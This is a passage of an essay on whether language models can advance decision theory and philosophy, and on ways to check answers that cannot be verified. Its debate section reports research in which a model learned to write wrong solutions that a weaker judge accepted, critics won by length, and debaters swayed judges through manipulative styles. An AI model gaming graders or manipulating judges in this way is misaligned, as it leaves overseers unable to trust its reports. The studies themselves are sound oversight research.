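In March 2026, a researcher who works on such questions said that a colleague tried to hand something over to a language model about once a day. According to the researcher, the models worked best as an improved search engine for finding relevant known facts. They often wrote useful code from known pieces, and occasionally completed technically dense but conceptually simple proofs by combining a few known facts. The researcher found them almost always useless for anything novel, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

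The five-and-ten problem involves all three kinds of task. Finding out that Löb's theorem explains why the agent takes the $5 is a matter of search. Deriving the bad choice from the theorem takes six simple steps, so a model might manage it by combining known facts. But the field still lacks a satisfactory definition of "what would happen if the agent took the $10", and a model that has read all the failed proposals can easily write another that sounds like them.

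This is the experience of one small team. The researcher did not name the models, which were older than those that solved hundreds of open mathematical problems later in the year. Some of those solutions came from combining existing methods, so a model that is good enough at combining known facts can produce something new. These successes are a reason to expect better results in agent foundations, especially on proofs. They are weaker evidence that models will do better on definitions, because people had already stated nearly all of the problems that the models solved.

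There are also few attempts to learn from. The researcher was replying to someone who had asked how people were using AI for agent foundations and other theoretical work on AI safety. That person assumed somebody was making a serious attempt, but had not heard of anyone.

A model that produces plausible but empty definitions could take up more of experts' time than it saves. To find out whether a definition is any good, people have to apply it to cases and try to prove things with it, which can take months. Ten minutes is only enough to reject obvious nonsense. If experts could recognise good ideas that quickly, a low success rate would not matter much. Even if only one suggestion in 100 were good, an expert would find a good one after about 17 hours on average, which is very little time for a new idea in a field that has been stuck for years.

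### AI-written papers in philosophy

Philosophers disagree about how good AI-written papers are. *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag* (Downes 2026) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, who thinks that, with a little human guidance, AI can write the sort of paper that makes up 95% of published philosophy in only a few hours. Daniel Greco has seen papers he suspected were AI-written as an editor and referee. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), he reported that these papers went on for pages while saying very little, or had other serious problems, and that he had never come across a good paper that looked AI-written.

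Weisberg and Greco could both be right, since Weisberg is describing what a model can do when an experienced philosopher guides it, and Greco is describing whatever people choose to submit. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals.

Greco can also judge AI-written papers only by the ones he suspects are AI-written. Suppose a referee receives 20 AI-written papers, 15 padded and 5 good, and she suspects AI only when she sees padding. She will conclude that AI-written papers are bad, because she will take the 5 good ones for human work.

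In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl uses detection software to estimate that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, and he finds that the share is increasing. The figure depends on the software and on how many false positives one accepts. It also doesn't measure how many of the ideas came from AI. A detector could flag a paper because a model wrote up the author's own ideas, and it could miss a paper whose author got the thesis from a model but wrote the text herself.

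Even if Weisberg's estimate is correct, a model might not be able to make progress on Newcomb's problem. Philosophers have published many competent papers about it since 1969 without resolving it. Most defend a known position against a new objection, or the reverse. If models can write these easily, they will add to the debate faster than people can, but the contributions that changed the debate most, such as the distinction between the quantities V and U, were unusual.

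### Goldstein's article

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article written mostly by Claude. It is the best-documented case of AI-written philosophy. The listed author, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, submitted it as an experiment.

Goldstein says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he worked with Claude "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". He supplied the thesis and focused the topic. He also developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest of the work.

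Some of the article's arguments were not Goldstein's, so it contains original work by Claude. But Goldstein had already decided what those arguments should establish. In mathematics, proving a statement someone else chose can be a great achievement, because a false statement has no valid proof. Philosophical arguments are much less constrained by whether their conclusions are true. A capable model can write equally good cases for taking one box and for taking both in Newcomb's problem, so its success in defending either thesis is little evidence that the thesis is true. Goldstein did a large part of the intellectual work by choosing which thesis deserved defending.

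Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes Goldstein as saying that his goal is to discover "new, important truths" and that using AI well increases the number people discover. A decision to publish his article can't confirm that AI helped him discover any. The editors knew how Goldstein had produced the article, and Linacre reports that they published it to start a debate about scholarship and research articles. Their acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it would have been if they had believed that a person wrote it.

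Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), notes that Goldstein included a report on how he had worked with Claude. Goldstein's article credits Claude in the acknowledgments but not as an author, because the publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI authors. His account on Daily Nous drew more than 340 comments from philosophers who were either furious or delighted.

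On 24 August, eleven days after that account appeared, Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that the journal would no longer publish AI-authored work. The reason given in the new policy is that there are many other ways to share new knowledge but few ways to identify talented researchers. That reason applies however good the AI's work is, so the ban is not a judgment of the article's arguments.

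The ban may lead published papers to understate how much models contribute. A philosopher who gets a valuable idea from a model and wants to publish it in the journal now has a reason to write the paper herself and not mention the model.

### Letting the model choose its thesis

Masashi Takeshita and Arata Matsuda (2026) left more of the thinking to the model. *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher") describes a system that writes a commentary on a published philosophy paper without human help. They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

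The system works in four stages, and in each stage the model writes a draft, evaluates it and revises it once:

1. **Idea.** The model proposes five commentaries, each with a target in the paper, a thesis, an argument and a reason why it matters. It rates them for relevance, originality, strength and significance, then develops the best one.
2. **Structure.** It plans 32 to 40 paragraphs and gives each a summary and a role in the paper.
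3. **Outline.** It writes the opening sentence of every paragraph and notes on how to continue.
4. **Manuscript.** It writes 3,000 to 4,000 words and may not depart from the outline.

The model chooses its own thesis, but Takeshita and Matsuda tell it what kinds of thesis to look for. It can criticise an inference, criticise a premise or principle, draw out further implications, or raise an objection that the paper overlooked and reply to it.

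Takeshita and Matsuda used one of their own papers as the target, which made them well placed to judge the results. The paper discusses what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "intuition pumps", thought experiments that prompt an intuitive judgment. Some are deceptive, meaning that a small change to the story produces a conflicting judgment. On their reading, Dennett would restrict the use of deceptive thought experiments. They reply that this would rule out too many thought experiments, and that philosophers should instead look for ways to decide which of the conflicting intuitions to trust. They suggest asking AI models for their judgments or combining the judgments of many people.

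The paper accepts that conflicting versions of a thought experiment have the same status unless there is a persuasive argument for favouring one. One of the generated commentaries objects that this proposal does not meet that standard. AI judgments and combined judgments favour one of the intuitions without showing that it has more authority than its rival. That still requires an argument, which, according to the commentary, the paper has not given.

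This is a reasonable objection, and it applies to decision theory. Newcomb's problem and the smoking gene case have the same structure, yet many people want to take one box in the first and smoke in the second. Polling philosophers or language models would show which intuition is more popular in each case, but evidential and causal theorists could both still ask why the more popular intuition should count for more.

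The commentary shows that a model from 2025 could find a real gap in an argument without a person pointing to it, but it offers no way to fill the gap. Takeshita and Matsuda found that the generated papers summarised their paper about as well as a human researcher would and clearly identified its weaknesses, though the criticism was sometimes shallow. They do not report changing their position in response.

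Their numerical results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 graded all the commentaries and gave its own more than 85 points out of 100. The rubric awards up to 45 points for the strength and clarity of the argument, 35 for understanding and originality, 15 for organisation, 5 for readability and 5 for relating the author's claims to other people's. As printed, these add up to 105, so a paper could reach 85 with only 15 of the 35 points for understanding and originality. Takeshita and Matsuda also tried GPT-5 as the grader, and it too preferred GPT-5.2's papers. That makes it less likely that GPT-5.2 was just favouring its own work, but two models from the same company may have similar preferences.

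The system also cannot check whether someone has already published its objection, so a grader could judge an idea original when specialists have known it for decades. Takeshita and Matsuda chose commentaries partly because philosophical literature is difficult to search automatically, and a commentary requires close knowledge of only one paper.

The models that wrote better papers had less varied ideas. Each model ran five times and produced 25 ideas in total:

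| Kind of idea | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise an inference | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Criticise a premise or principle | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Draw out implications | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Raise an objection and reply | 10 | 7 | 0 |

In all five runs, GPT-5.2 selected a criticism of an inference. If it had picked one of its five ideas at random each time, the chance of this would have been at most 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.11. In all five selected ideas, GPT-5.2 also argued that the paper's position did not deal adequately with its own problem.

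Such repetition makes it less useful to run a model many times. A commentary by GPT-5.2 cost about a dollar, so 300 attempts would cost about $300. If the attempts were independent, even a 1% chance of an important idea each time would probably be enough. But if the 300 attempts contain only ten different ideas, the chance that at least one of them is important is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Five runs on a single paper can't show how general the pattern is, and newer models may behave differently. But Strohmaier similarly finds that models struggle to produce truly innovative insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points. He adds that nobody has specialised these systems for philosophical innovation, so their weakness may partly reflect what companies have chosen to train them for.

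### Pensatura

Pensatura, a system that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing, keeps its arguments so that later work can use, challenge and extend them, rather than producing a single commentary and starting from nothing on the next run. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, calls the aim "philosophy on demand", available quickly enough to inform important decisions. His example is an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own tests.

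Pensatura divides a question into tasks for AI models, which investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and construct an overall answer. Each stored argument consists of premises, a conclusion and an explicit claim about how the premises support the conclusion. That claim can have its own grounds and objections. When the system interprets a text, it keeps the source and any rival readings. It also separates what an author argued from later improvements to the argument.

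The separate support claim would be useful in decision theory. The case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem might look like this:

- **Premise 1:** The agent's choice cannot affect what is in the boxes.
- **Premise 2:** Whatever is in them, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one.
- **Conclusion:** It is rational to take both.
- **Support claim:** If an act does better in every possible state, and the agent cannot affect which state holds, then the act is rational.

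An evidential theorist accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. She can record her disagreement as an objection to the claim that the premises support the conclusion, which she couldn't do if the record listed only objections to premises. A causal theorist can then give grounds for that claim, and the evidential theorist can object to those grounds. The exchange must eventually stop, probably at a principle that only one side finds obvious.

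Pensatura also uses Lean to check formalised arguments. Lean would reject the argument above if it contained only the two premises, because neither mentions rationality. If someone adds the support claim as a third premise, the conclusion follows and Lean accepts the argument. The evidential theorist will then reject the third premise. Formalising the argument would show exactly where she disagrees, but it would give her no reason to change her mind.

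Storing arguments can make research cumulative, but it can also make errors cumulative. Suppose that a later argument relies on ten earlier conclusions, each 95% likely to be true and independent of the others. The probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Linking each conclusion to its grounds should help with this, since anyone who refutes a premise can find the conclusions that depend on it. But someone has to notice the bad premise first, and there may be far too much to read. Clay reports that Pensatura already uses around 2 billion tokens a day, or roughly 1.5 billion words, and expects hundreds of billions of tokens a day by the end of March 2027. If only a thousandth of the current output ended up in stored arguments, it would take a dozen people reading eight hours a day to keep up.

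Clay and Ontiveros report a working prototype that includes the storage scheme, uses Lean and has some machinery for assessing probabilities. It currently covers philosophical questions about AI research, and they plan to extend it. Clay finds the prototype more impressive than he had imagined possible in 2019, but a developer's impression of his own system is weak evidence that its answers are right. He asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success for such a system. Weinberg, who introduces Clay's post, calls Pensatura an interesting experiment and doubts that philosophy consists of finding answers.

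### What the models have contributed

A contribution to decision theory can be a proof, a new case, a definition, an argument that changes informed opinion, or a verdict between rival theories. The attempts so far cover only some of these.

| Attempt | Kind of contribution | Who supplied the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, March 2026 | occasional proofs from known facts | researchers chose the problems; models combined the facts |
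| Goldstein's article | arguments for a thesis | Goldstein supplied the thesis and some arguments; Claude supplied the rest |
| Takeshita and Matsuda's system | objections to a published argument | the models, using four strategies that people had listed |
| Pensatura | a format for storing arguments | Clay and Ontiveros designed the system |

None of these cases resolves an open conceptual problem in decision theory or elsewhere in philosophy. None contains a new decision problem comparable to Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, or a definition that other researchers have adopted. The clearest case of a model supplying the central idea is the objection to Takeshita and Matsuda's paper, which concerns a single step in that paper.

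Human philosophers have not resolved Newcomb's problem after more than half a century of trying, so the lack of a resolution from models does not show that models are worse than people at this work. The lack of smaller contributions is more informative, because people do make those, and a model could present a new case like the seller case in a few lines.

Researchers take longer to recognise a good definition than a good new case. The Center on Long-Term Risk published its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in 2026, several years after Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea. If a model had proposed an equally useful definition this summer, researchers might not have recognised its value yet. So the record is better evidence that models have not produced good new cases than that they have not produced good definitions.

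### The AI Philosophy Competition

A competition organised by the philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley will soon provide more examples. Its purpose is to measure AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community" (Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though some human guidance was allowed. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

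The judges include David Chalmers, John Hawthorne, Hilary Greaves, Kenny Easwaran and Daniel Greco, the editor who had not yet seen a good paper that looked AI-written. The three best essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods.

Every entrant also had to explain how they produced each essay. These reports may be more informative than the ranking, because an excellent essay could be produced in very different ways. One entrant might give a model a thesis and correct its drafts, as Goldstein did. Another might ask for a thousand essays on any topic and submit the best three. The ideas in those three would be the model's, but the entrant would have judged which were worth reading. Unless she says how many essays she rejected, the judges can't tell whether the model usually writes well or did so only three times in a thousand.

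The reports could also show whether the best methods are likely to remain useful as models improve. Some will compensate for faults that AI companies would probably fix anyway, such as padded prose. A method that helped a model choose better questions would be more valuable, since it might still help better models.

At least one would-be entrant was an AI agent, called Clips, which wrote to Weinberg on 1 October about a 2,300-word essay it had generated. The rules let autonomous agents enter but require a "human custodian" who gives a real name and email address, and Clips had a problem with this condition. Clips described itself as autonomous, but that doesn't show how much its operator had told it to do. Naming a custodian won't show this either, because the custodian may handle the submission without having contributed to the philosophy.

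The competition can show how good experts think the best AI-written essays are, but not directly how they compare with human work, because all the entries are mainly AI-generated and the judges know this. The judges may rate an essay too generously because it is impressive for a machine, or too harshly because it is AI-generated.

Philosophers' standards for AI may also change with familiarity. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues, in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions and discussed AI's role in philosophy. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence, but also drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking.

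The participants may have learned from experience that a fluent, well-organised answer can lack insight, or they may have raised the standard whenever a model met it. To separate these explanations, judges would need to write down their standard before reading any answers. First Proof fixed its mathematical problems in advance for a similar reason. The judges of a philosophy competition could state beforehand what an essay on Newcomb's problem would have to contain to count as progress, then apply that description to human and AI essays without knowing which were which.

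## Ways to check an answer that nobody can verify

Suppose a language model argues that an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, Omega asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Paying is the better policy before the toss, but it gains the agent nothing once the coin has landed tails. No experiment or agreed proof can show whether the model is right.

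For answers that nobody can verify, researchers and writers have suggested checks such as testing the model's skill, its record on other questions or its performance against an opponent. Such a check helps only if models that do well on it are also more likely to be right about Omega, the hypothetical predictor in problems such as Newcomb's.

### Grading for skill

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade models on how well they reason, and developers modify the models to earn better grades. Once the models are better at philosophy than most people, they grade the next generation of models, which grades the one after it. Graders reward good reasoning whether or not they agree with the conclusion, though they can treat a wild enough conclusion as evidence of bad reasoning.

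The ladder assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people can see that Derek Parfit does very good philosophy without being able to do it at his level. The assumption has to hold at every stage, because each generation must assess reasoning that is better than its own.

To apply the ladder to counterfactual mugging, philosophers would grade essays on both sides, and the last generation of models would be used to decide whether the agent should pay. The difficulty starts with the first grades, which would depend on which theory the philosophers accept, even if they were trying to grade skill. An essay in favour of paying has to address the objection that the agent already knows the coin landed tails. One possible reply is that a rational agent follows the policy that looked best before the toss. A supporter of UDT will consider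 the objection answered, but a causal theorist will think the reply assumes what it is meant to prove, and will mark the essay down for poor reasoning. The experts who rated objections for Cooper and colleagues agreed more than this example suggests, so the first stage may still be feasible.

Later stages are harder to check. Suppose that each generation's grades have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the generation before, and that each generation's departures are unrelated to earlier ones. After five generations, the correlation with the philosophers' grades is

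0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The ladder is meant to produce some change, since later graders should notice things that people missed. But the philosophers would see the same falling correlation whether the graders were improving or drifting away from good philosophy.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how a grader weaker than the model it grades can fail. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, and a smaller Gemini model judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. The first model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its grades kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers could detect this only because they had the correct answers, which nobody has for open problems in decision theory.

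Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ladder might fail because the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case greater skill would never decide between them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several ladders with different models and trusting the answers on which they converge, though agreement is weaker evidence if the models share training data. In an interview with the blogger for Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, Fin Moorhouse doubted that models grading models would work as well as the plan requires.

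### Choosing rules of reasoning by their record

Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general rules for forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the systems that did best the questions whose answers can't be checked.

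In counterfactual mugging, a system that trusts intuitions about cases might refuse to pay because giving away $100 for nothing looks absurd, while one that trusts general principles might pay anyway. If the second system had the better record, the plan would favour paying.

The plan assumes that rules which work on checkable questions also work on uncheckable ones. Physics offers some support for this, since physicists have often done well by trusting a simple theory over their intuitions, and perhaps decision theorists should too. But physicists used experiments to find out *which* intuitions to give up. Decision theorists who are willing to override intuitions would still have to decide whether to override the one against paying Omega or the one in favour of following good policies.

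Forecasting is an even less direct test. Two systems can assign the same probability to every event, including one half to tails before the toss and near certainty afterwards, and so get the same forecasting score, but still disagree about whether to pay. Forecasters who ignore evidence do badly, but this doesn't favour refusal, because a UDT agent doesn't ignore how the coin landed. It knows the coin landed tails and would bet on it, but denies that this is a reason to abandon its policy.

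A good record can also be partly luck. Suppose that 20 systems each have an 80% chance of answering any checkable question correctly, and that each answers its own set of 1,000 questions. The standard deviation of a system's score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The best of the 20 will typically score about 2.4 points above the average, even though all are equally good. If they disagree about Omega, choosing the contest winner's answer means choosing at random. Adding questions would reduce this problem but would not make the questions more relevant to Omega.

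Bentham's Bulldog also recognises that success may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which good rules of reasoning cannot supply, but replies that a superintelligence might have better intuitions than people because it would lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem. This would help if the reluctance to pay Omega were such a bias, but the two sides disagree about whether it is a bias or a correct judgment.

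### Arguing both sides before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

Early results with biased judges were encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate guided people towards the facts more effectively than consultancy did. Human judges were 70.1% accurate, and AI judges with assigned personas were 78.5% accurate.

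In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair, one arguing for each statement. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic, and each person judged one debate. They also tried AI judges.

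| Judge | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people | debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly improved people's judgments but did not make them reliable. The percentages for individual judges are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 after debate. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about ten points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

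People's more confident judgments were more often correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75%, though only just over a quarter of the judgments remained. Confidence probably wouldn't help with contested questions in decision theory, since people on both sides of Newcomb's problem tend to find their own answer obvious.

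A judge can also be swayed by an argument's style rather than its merits. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit biases in human judgment. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only manipulative arguments that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average attempt at manipulation may have less effect. But a model trained to win debates could find more effective styles by trial and error.

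Kenton and colleagues observed something similar when they added a critic to their mathematics experiment. The critic argued that each solution was wrong, and training rewarded it when the judge agreed. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. With a limit of up to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore made weaker judges more useful, but the researchers had to discover the right restrictions. In a debate about Omega, they couldn't check whether a critic was informing the judge or fooling it, because they would have no correct answers to compare with the judge's decisions.

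*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate made no difference in the other two, where the critic had no such advantage and the judge tended to report the critic's opinion without checking it. Rebuttals added almost nothing in any pairing.

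A judge could check only part of a debate about Omega. If the critic says that a policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950, the judge can do the arithmetic, but the judge has nothing against which to check a claim that rationality applies to policies rather than single acts. Nobody can measure whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising the right answer, either.

The closest experiment to this situation is an earlier one in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. The researchers first asked four models for their views on 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one. They kept 145 questions on which every model's view was stable. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model as judge.

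Models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is also a concern for contested questions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently favour FDT, which recommends paying Omega in the version that compares policies. If they debated whether to pay, the side for paying might win because training had given both debaters that opinion. Swapping sides would not remove this advantage, since each would argue better for paying. Debaters trained to hold opposite views would make the contest fairer.

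In the same experiment, the second speaker had an advantage when the debaters took turns. Models that could choose a side tended to prefer the one the judge seemed likely to favour, based on the judge's description. In direct comparisons, another model rated arguments *against* a debater's own view as better written than arguments for it. Persuasiveness and apparent quality can therefore favour opposite sides, and without an agreed answer, nobody can say which is the better guide.

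Wei Dai raises a more basic difficulty in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. A proof can end a debate in mathematics, perhaps after a round or two of finding and repairing mistakes, but in philosophy each reply can prompt another, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every question. If every argument has three serious replies, ten rounds allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lines of argument, and a judge hears only one. That one is enough if both sides choose their best replies and it ends at something the judge can check. Arguments about Omega usually end at whether to evaluate acts or policies, which the judge can't settle without already having an opinion on it.

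### Rediscovering a hidden result

Another approach is to test a model on a problem that people have already solved. Researchers would remove the solution and everything that depends on it from the training text, train the model, and see whether it finds the solution itself. If it does, they have some reason to take its ideas about unsolved problems seriously.

For counterfactual mugging, researchers could train a model on text that includes Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker but leaves out UDT and Nesov's case. They would then ask the model what is wrong with causal and evidential decision theory. A successful answer might include the proposal to judge policies from a standpoint before any observation, and the further point that this could require an agent to pay for a benefit she can no longer receive.

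Such a success would be impressive, but it would not settle whether to pay, because the model would have rediscovered both UDT and the main objection to it. The test can show that a model finds ideas that experts value, but we have to assume that this ability extends to new problems. It therefore works better with results whose value is less disputed. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller is a good candidate, because a causal theorist can use her own formula to check that she would buy a losing box.

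*Leakage* is the main threat to the test. A model may have learned the hidden result from some text that the researchers failed to remove. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of leakage, that a model which has seen the result reproduces it 80% of the time, and that one which has not seen it finds it 5% of the time. If the model succeeds, the probability that the result had leaked is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

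Even a fairly small chance of leakage can make a model's success more likely to come from memory than from discovery, especially when discoveries are rare.

Removing every page that contains the words "counterfactual mugging" would not be enough, because someone may have described the case in other words or discussed the general idea of honouring agreements one would have made. A cutoff date of 2008 seems safer, but later ideas can still get in through edits to pages with old dates or through text generated by newer models. Stricter filters also leave less text for training. A model trained only on old text might fail because it is weak in general, and we could then infer little about newer models from its failure.

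Arbitrary details can sometimes reveal that a model is drawing on text from its training data. If it invents a similar case with a payment of $100 and a prize of $10,000, it has probably seen Nesov's post. The absence of such details proves little, because the model may have learned the idea without them.

The researchers can also leak the answer through their questions. A question about "policies chosen before observing anything" gives away much of the solution, and even asking about one particular problem suggests that it has an interesting answer. They could mix the real problem with others that had no interesting answer and see whether the model claims discoveries in those too. Graders who know the hidden result may also read it into a vague answer, so it would help to have them grade the answer alongside vague ones from models that had no chance of finding the result.

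Finally, a model might propose an idea as good as UDT and fail the test because the idea differs from UDT. Researchers would then have to judge the idea on its merits, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Tournaments of decision theories

Simulations can also test decision theories against each other. A programmer writes an agent for each theory, runs the agents through thousands of simulated decisions and compares their winnings. This can reveal consequences that nobody had worked out by hand, and it needs no judge. It assumes that the theory whose agent wins the most is the best one, and that the programmer has chosen the right environment and the right way to count winnings.

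In counterfactual mugging, small changes to the environment reverse the result. The table gives the average winnings per game of an agent that always pays Omega and one that always refuses:

| Environment | Pays | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicts perfectly; all games count | $4,950 | $0 |
| Omega predicts perfectly; only games that land tails count | −$100 | $0 |
| Omega guesses at random; all games count | $2,450 | $2,500 |
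| Half the games are with No-mega, who rewards those who would refuse Omega | $2,475 | $5,000 |

The effect of Omega's accuracy is easy to calculate. If it predicts correctly with probability a, whichever policy the agent follows, the average winnings are

Paying: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000a = 5,000a − 50

Refusing: 0.5 × 10,000(1 − a) = 5,000 − 5,000a

Paying has the higher expected value if Omega's accuracy, a, is greater than 0.505, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. This makes the result robust to errors in prediction, but it is much less robust to the presence of No-mega.

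The first two rows of the table describe the same simulation. The agents make the same choices and receive the same money, but the programmer counts different games. Counting all the games evaluates a policy from before the toss, as UDT does, while counting only the games where the coin landed tails evaluates an act by someone who knows the result. The programmer therefore has to take a side in the dispute before anyone can tell which agent won the tournament.

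When agents play each other, there is a similar choice between mixing the theories' agents and keeping them separate. In Dai's mixed population, the CDT agents win slightly more than the UDT agents, because they defect against opponents who cooperate. If each theory's agents play only among themselves, UDT agents average $1,000,000 and CDT agents $1,000.

One response is to use environments that resemble those AI agents will actually face, where they may meet copies of themselves or opponents that can read their code. The tournament would then show which program a company should deploy, which is useful for engineering. But a causal theorist could submit a program that pays Omega after tails without giving up her theory, just as she could submit FairBot, because a program submitted before the toss affects what Omega predicts. She can still hold that someone who made no such arrangement should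 refuse to pay after tails.

Programmers also have to turn each theory into code. For FDT, they must decide in each environment what depends on the agent's decision function. If FDT wins, those choices may be part of the reason.

### What people would endorse on reflection

These proposals all involve looking for signs that an answer is correct. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that AIs should aim instead to extend human concepts to new cases in the way that people would endorse on reflection.

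The argument starts from an analogy with machine learning. People learn concepts such as honesty from a limited range of familiar cases, much as a model learns from training data. They are unsure how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases, and philosophy is one way to work this out. People compare their intuitions about cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together.

AIs will face many unfamiliar cases and cannot always ask people what to do. Carlsmith's main example of this problem is manipulation. A superintelligent system might be able to predict how a person would respond to any wording of a question. It could then get any answer by choosing the wording, so asking "would this be manipulative?" could itself be manipulative. The system has to judge what counts as manipulation in new cases without relying on the person's answer.

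Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, but that people can still care how an AI extends them, so he calls the aim "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. An AI needs both the ability to reason this way and the disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability and worries more about the disposition, since an AI may know what people would conclude and not act on it.

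Applied to Omega, this approach means asking how people would extend the idea of a rational choice after careful reflection. In most familiar cases, the best policy and the best act coincide, so ordinary usage doesn't settle what to do when they differ. One could compare paying Omega to paying up after losing a fair bet, which most people think one should do, although the bettor agreed to the bet beforehand and the agent never agreed to Omega's game. One could also compare it to giving money to a stranger who tells a good story, in which case refusing looks sensible. People would have to decide on reflection which comparison is closer, and they may disagree.

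Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, comparing the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar question of whose values an AI should serve, and does not try to answer either. He says borderline cases often matter less, partly because they may have no answer. But he names decision theory as a possible exception, because AIs that approach it wrongly could do catastrophic harm in conflicts and negotiations. He thinks people should first build systems that don't go rogue and then use them to help with the harder philosophy, so they don't need to resolve such questions before building advanced AI.

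He relies largely on familiar tools to check progress. Developers could train models on excellent examples of human reasoning, use the best human evaluators, extend their judgment with methods such as debate, and study how models reason when they have time to reflect. His proposal therefore has many of the same difficulties as ladders and debates, but these methods would only have to identify what people would endorse, which could be easier than identifying what is true.

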